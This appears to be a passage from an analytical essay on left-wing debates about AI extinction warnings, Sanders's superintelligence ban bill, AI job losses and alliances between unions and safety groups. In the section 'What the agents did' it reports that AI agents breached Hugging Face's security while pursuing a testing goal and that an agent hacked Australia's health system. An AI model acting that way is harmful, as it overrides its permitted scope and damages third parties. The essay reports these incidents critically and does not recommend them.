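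The polls can't show that, because their questions differed. Someone might want AI to slow down because of jobs or electricity bills and still consider extinction very unlikely. In the NBC exit poll in November, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do more harm than good, but that was a third question, and only people who had voted were asked. Even if the wording had been identical, nobody could separate the effect of the Pentagon's posts from that of the Hugging Face break-in, Coxon's thread or Amodei's essay.

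The polls show that most Americans were already uneasy about AI before the administration attacked effective altruism, and that most still were afterwards. This is a problem for Sankar's argument, because the supposed elite and most of the public seem to agree about slowing AI down. The polls don't prove that the campaign failed, since worry might have risen further without it.

Singer mainly fears that AI safety will become a partisan issue, as climate change did, which would make international cooperation impossible. As late as 24 September, Curi and Caputo described concern about AI safety as bipartisan. If pollsters repeat the Politico question, a widening gap between Republicans and Democrats would be an early sign that Singer is right.

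## How the left divided over extinction warnings, 2025 to 2026

If AI safety becomes a partisan issue, it isn't clear which side the left will take. On 16 September 2026, the socialist writer Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* that warnings of extinction help AI companies raise money. A week later Senator Bernie Sanders, America's best-known socialist, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence because it might kill everyone. Other writers on the left thought AI might well be dangerous but wanted nothing to do with effective altruism or its donors.

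### Doom as a sales pitch

Two books from 2025 set out the sceptical case. In *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote *Stochastic Parrots*, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that "AI" is largely a marketing term for various kinds of automation. They think people who predict doom and people who promise paradise make the same sales pitch, that the machines are immensely powerful. In *More Everything Forever*, the astrophysicist and science writer Adam Becker argues that Silicon Valley's visions of superintelligence, immortality and space colonies are mostly implausible, and that they let billionaires present their own interests as humanity's salvation. Becker is more convincing about Mars than about AI, because radiation and thin air are hard to get around, while AI engineers have kept overcoming the obstacles they face.

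Seymour accepts that people like Coxon and Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose warnings spread that September, are sincere. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Saying that AI could kill everyone implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which attracts investment.
2. It also gives careful people a reason to build AI before reckless people do.
3. The threat depends on AI having goals of its own, but a language model has no more goals than a thermostat.
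4. The warnings therefore serve the companies, whatever the speakers believe, while AI's actual harms continue.

The suspicion has a precedent in GPT-2, a model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous and later released anyway. According to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, nothing happened except that people became more curious about OpenAI.

Gebru thinks the companies have a more specific motive. Interviewed by Duran (2026) in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she describes a coded message that we get utopia if "the good guys" control the machine god and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects the louder warnings to planned stock market listings and defence contracts, but also says the companies were using the danger as an excuse not to list. Anthropic listed two weeks later. Her theory is very hard to refute because it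 can explain both a listing and the lack of one.

Better evidence would be whether the warnings made the companies money. In September they seemed to do the opposite. Futrelle (2026) reports in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?* that chip stocks plunged after Amodei's essay on pacing AI. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) adds that politicians were calling for hearings and pauses just when OpenAI and Anthropic needed rapid growth to justify their valuations. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in the newsletter thezvi that companies running a fear campaign wouldn't discourage their staff from joining in. In early December, Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported that Amodei had announced a halt to developing Anthropic's most advanced models. If that halt lasts, it would cost Anthropic far too much to make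 sense as marketing.

This doesn't fully settle whether the warnings are marketing. The chip makers that lost money didn't issue the warnings, and customers may prefer the AI company that sounds most responsible. Anthropic still listed at $1.5 trillion. But marketing can't explain where the fear came from, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom were warning about superintelligence years before anyone was selling chatbots.

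### What the agents did

Seymour's claim about goals is easier to check. He describes a language model as a fixed function that runs when someone uses it and doesn't persist over time. That is a fair description of a model on its own, but companies now run models as agents. The software around an agent's model calls it repeatedly, stores notes and gives it tools, so the system can work on a task for days.

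In July 2026, eight weeks before Seymour's article, hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to break into Hugging Face. According to Big Technology, they exploited the company's security gaps in pursuit of a testing goal. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had hacked the country's health care system, according to a speech by Sanders reported in Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*. The harm to the victims was the same whether or not the agents really had goals.

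The sceptics were therefore wrong if they meant that AI systems can't do serious things nobody intended. Sceptics can still say that the agents at Hugging Face were working on a task people had given them, and that none of this shows AI would try to kill anyone. Big Technology also calls estimates like Hubinger's 10% guesswork. That is reasonable, but a risk nobody can measure isn't necessarily small. The sceptical position would look much stronger if such incidents became rarer as models grew more capable, without anyone adding safeguards.

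Bender's complaint about the press holds up better. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, she objects to how journalists decide who counts as an expert. She says they interview industry insiders credulously and ignore critics or treat them as token sceptics. Coxon got more attention than people who had studied AI's harms for a decade. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, adds that people who write rules for "a future fantasy" lose sight of who holds power now. But a rule requiring companies to report incidents like the one at Hugging Face would deal with the present as much as the future.

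Torres is harder to classify. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres attributes the sudden interest in extinction partly to an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicise Coxon's resignation, an allegation conservative critics of effective altruism were also making. Torres also complains, in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026), that journalists interview people like Bostrom and Soares without explaining their movement's part in starting the race to superintelligence.

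Yet Torres also supports a moratorium and doesn't think superintelligence would be harmless. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) argues that most people in the TESCREAL movement want our species to be replaced by "posthumans" who would be transformed versions of ourselves. On this view, even an AI that did exactly what its makers wanted could end humanity as we know it. A survey could test the paper's claim by asking AI safety researchers whether they want such a replacement and would accept it without everyone else's consent.

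### Dangerous AI and bad philosophy

Talking Points Memo, a liberal political site, separates the flaws of effective altruism from the question of whether AI is dangerous, a distinction many of the movement's critics miss. It calls the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism ("ERL") a mix of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and says it is troubling that so many people who fear AI believe them. But it also says "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

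AlgorithmWatch had made the fullest case for this position a year earlier. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks. But they object to treating superintelligence as inevitable, because people then debate how to align it instead of whether to build it. They also point out that a 10% risk of extinction is an opinion about something that has never happened, whereas anyone can check a 50% chance of heads by tossing a coin many times. Like Torres, they add that multiplying such an estimate by vast numbers of future lives makes violations of living people's rights look trivial.

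They describe a chain of events that longtermists tend to overlook. Violations of human rights could weaken democracy, and weaker democracies could fail to cooperate, leaving humanity unable to deal with an existential threat. Longtermists should take that seriously by their own standards. But any estimate of how likely that chain is would also be an opinion, so the objection to false precision applies to both sides.

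The charge of treating AGI as inevitable fits Altman, whom Loi and colleagues quote as confident that OpenAI knows how to build it. It doesn't fit Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban. The objection to multiplying is an argument against strong longtermism, but not against fearing AI. Loi and colleagues also wrote that longtermists conveniently choose risks that don't threaten companies' business models. That claim was plausible in 2025, but much less so after the calls for a pause a year later.

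The New Republic mainly argues that effective altruism makes rich people's pursuit of wealth and power look noble. One of its examples is a charity that spends $10,000 a week helping former prisoners find jobs. It calculates that the same money spent on malaria nets could save as many as eight lives a week, so a strict effective altruist might call the job programme harmful. Eight is too high, because at the $4,000 to $5,000 per life that effective altruists themselves use, the money would save two or three. The dilemma is still real, though, and the magazine doesn't explain how a donor who could afford only one should choose.

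These writers didn't join the administration's campaign. In The Nation, Futrelle calls the alleged globalist plot a conspiracy theory. Mother Jones criticises the New York Post for an article about Soares's romantic partner that barely discussed his work.

A discovery about AI wouldn't refute this position, because it is compatible with any level of danger. Its weak point is that it has to explain why effective altruists were already paying for work on AI risk when Andrew Ng was comparing it to overpopulation on Mars. If their method helped them notice the problem early, that counts in the method's favour. Critics could answer that effective altruists had read a lot of science fiction and been lucky, but critics need some explanation. They also need other donors. Humanity AI, the foundations' $500 million programme, shows that such money exists, but the programme spreads it across areas ranging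 from education to security.

### Sanders joins extinction to jobs

Sanders's first warnings were about billionaires and jobs. In December 2025 he asked how people would pay the rent "if there are no jobs", and said that men like Musk and Zuckerberg wanted AI to make them richer and more powerful (Mint's *Why Bernie Sanders is targeting ‘richest people in the world’*). He called for a moratorium on new data centres so that democracy could catch up. In March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez turned the proposal into a bill. In their summary, quoted in TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders and AOC want to try and pause US data center* (2026), they warned of a race to eliminate hundreds of millions of jobs or to build an AI that "destroys the planet".

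On 23 September Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. According to thezvi, Casar became convinced of the danger by reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)).

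The sponsors' press release, republished in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms people in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. The bill would ban it permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and individuals up to 20 years in prison. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that the bill also targets AI that builds better AI without human input.

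The best argument for combining the issues of AI job loss and extinction is that they have a common cause. A few very rich people are deciding how fast to build AI, and everyone else bears the risk. Voters seem able to worry about both. In polling quoted by thezvi, 80% thought widespread job loss from AI was at least somewhat likely within five to ten years, and 64% said the same of a threat to humanity's survival.

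This position would be wrong if billionaires weren't the main cause. Governments also compete, and a publicly owned laboratory might race against China just as hard as a private one. The remedies can also conflict. In June Sanders proposed a sovereign wealth fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. If the fund kept shares in those companies, the public would lose money whenever Congress slowed them down. And a ban on superintelligence would not help workers whose employers replace them with existing models.

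Sanders's emphasis has also changed. On 2 December 2026 he told the Senate that AI could eliminate many millions of jobs, but that his greatest concern was the future of the human race. Supporters of the distraction argument could cite that ranking, but Sanders still raises job losses, and he was promoting bills on data centres and the wealth fund before he introduced his superintelligence bill.

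### How many jobs AI has taken

Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. American employers lay off roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so AI would account for about 0.3% of the total.

The count could be too high. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because using AI sounds better to investors than having hired too many people. Thubron (2025) notes in *Bernie Sanders calls for a pause on new AI data centers* that such explanations might not always be true.

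It could also be much too low. It leaves out companies that don't give AI as a reason, freelancers who lose clients, and jobs that employers never advertise. These unadvertised jobs may matter most for young people. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Goldman itself thinks AI is holding back employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

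Goldman also estimates that construction tied to data centres has 319,000 more jobs than its usual trend would predict. That is more than all the layoffs Goldman counted, though a graphic designer can't easily become an electrician. Sanders's data centre moratorium would therefore threaten many working-class jobs. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although hiring had stalled. So the evidence supports claims of job losses in some occupations, but not yet of the mass unemployment that Sanders fears.

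The laboratories do discuss AI's effect on work. Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and in April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on robots and a four-day week. The Straits Times suspects that this, too, is marketing, but admits the ideas aren't terrible. Safety funders have done less, and none of the categories in Coefficient's AI safety totals covers employment.

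### Working with AI safety groups

Unions and safety groups still cooperated. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute helped organise *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which opposes a "race to replace" people. Its supporters include the AFL-CIO's technology institute, the American Federation of Teachers, Public Citizen and the actors' union, alongside Pause AI and an Estonian effective altruism group. Steve Bannon also signed, as did Mike Kubzansky, who runs the Omidyar Network, one of Humanity AI's lead funders.

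That spring the AFL-CIO and others sent Congress a letter about AI at work, which the Economic Policy Institute published in *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026). The AI safety campaign groups Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation signed it, and the Future of Life Institute added its name after it was sent. The table compares the two documents with the sponsors' summary of the Sanders–Casar bill.

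| | Pro-Human Declaration | Letter on workers | Sanders–Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Nothing | Permanent ban |
| Jobs | Warns of replacement; wants prosperity shared | Main subject | Nothing |
| Discrimination | Nothing | Among the first risks named | Nothing |
| Data centres' effects on the environment | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

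Each side has signed the other's document. But discrimination, the harm Crawford and Gebru began with, does not appear in any of the declaration's 33 principles. An alliance that includes Bannon would have trouble agreeing on what counts as discrimination, so leaving it out may have been necessary to get his support.

The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September exposed other disagreements. Sanders hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon, who spoke next, wanted to remove all Chinese nationals from American laboratories (WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026)). World Socialist Web Site's *The “Pro-Human Assembly” on AI* (2026) attacked Sanders and two union presidents, Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO and Randi Weingarten of the teachers' federation, for sharing a platform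 with the "fascist right".

Shuler's priorities are closer to the letter than to the bill. In April, Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) quoted her at an event about putting workers in charge of how AI is introduced, where she called the race to advance AI without protections for people "reckless and dangerous". Sanders plans to reintroduce the superintelligence ban in January 2027. The unions will then have to decide how much of their lobbying to devote to it and how much to laws about surveillance, firing and pay.
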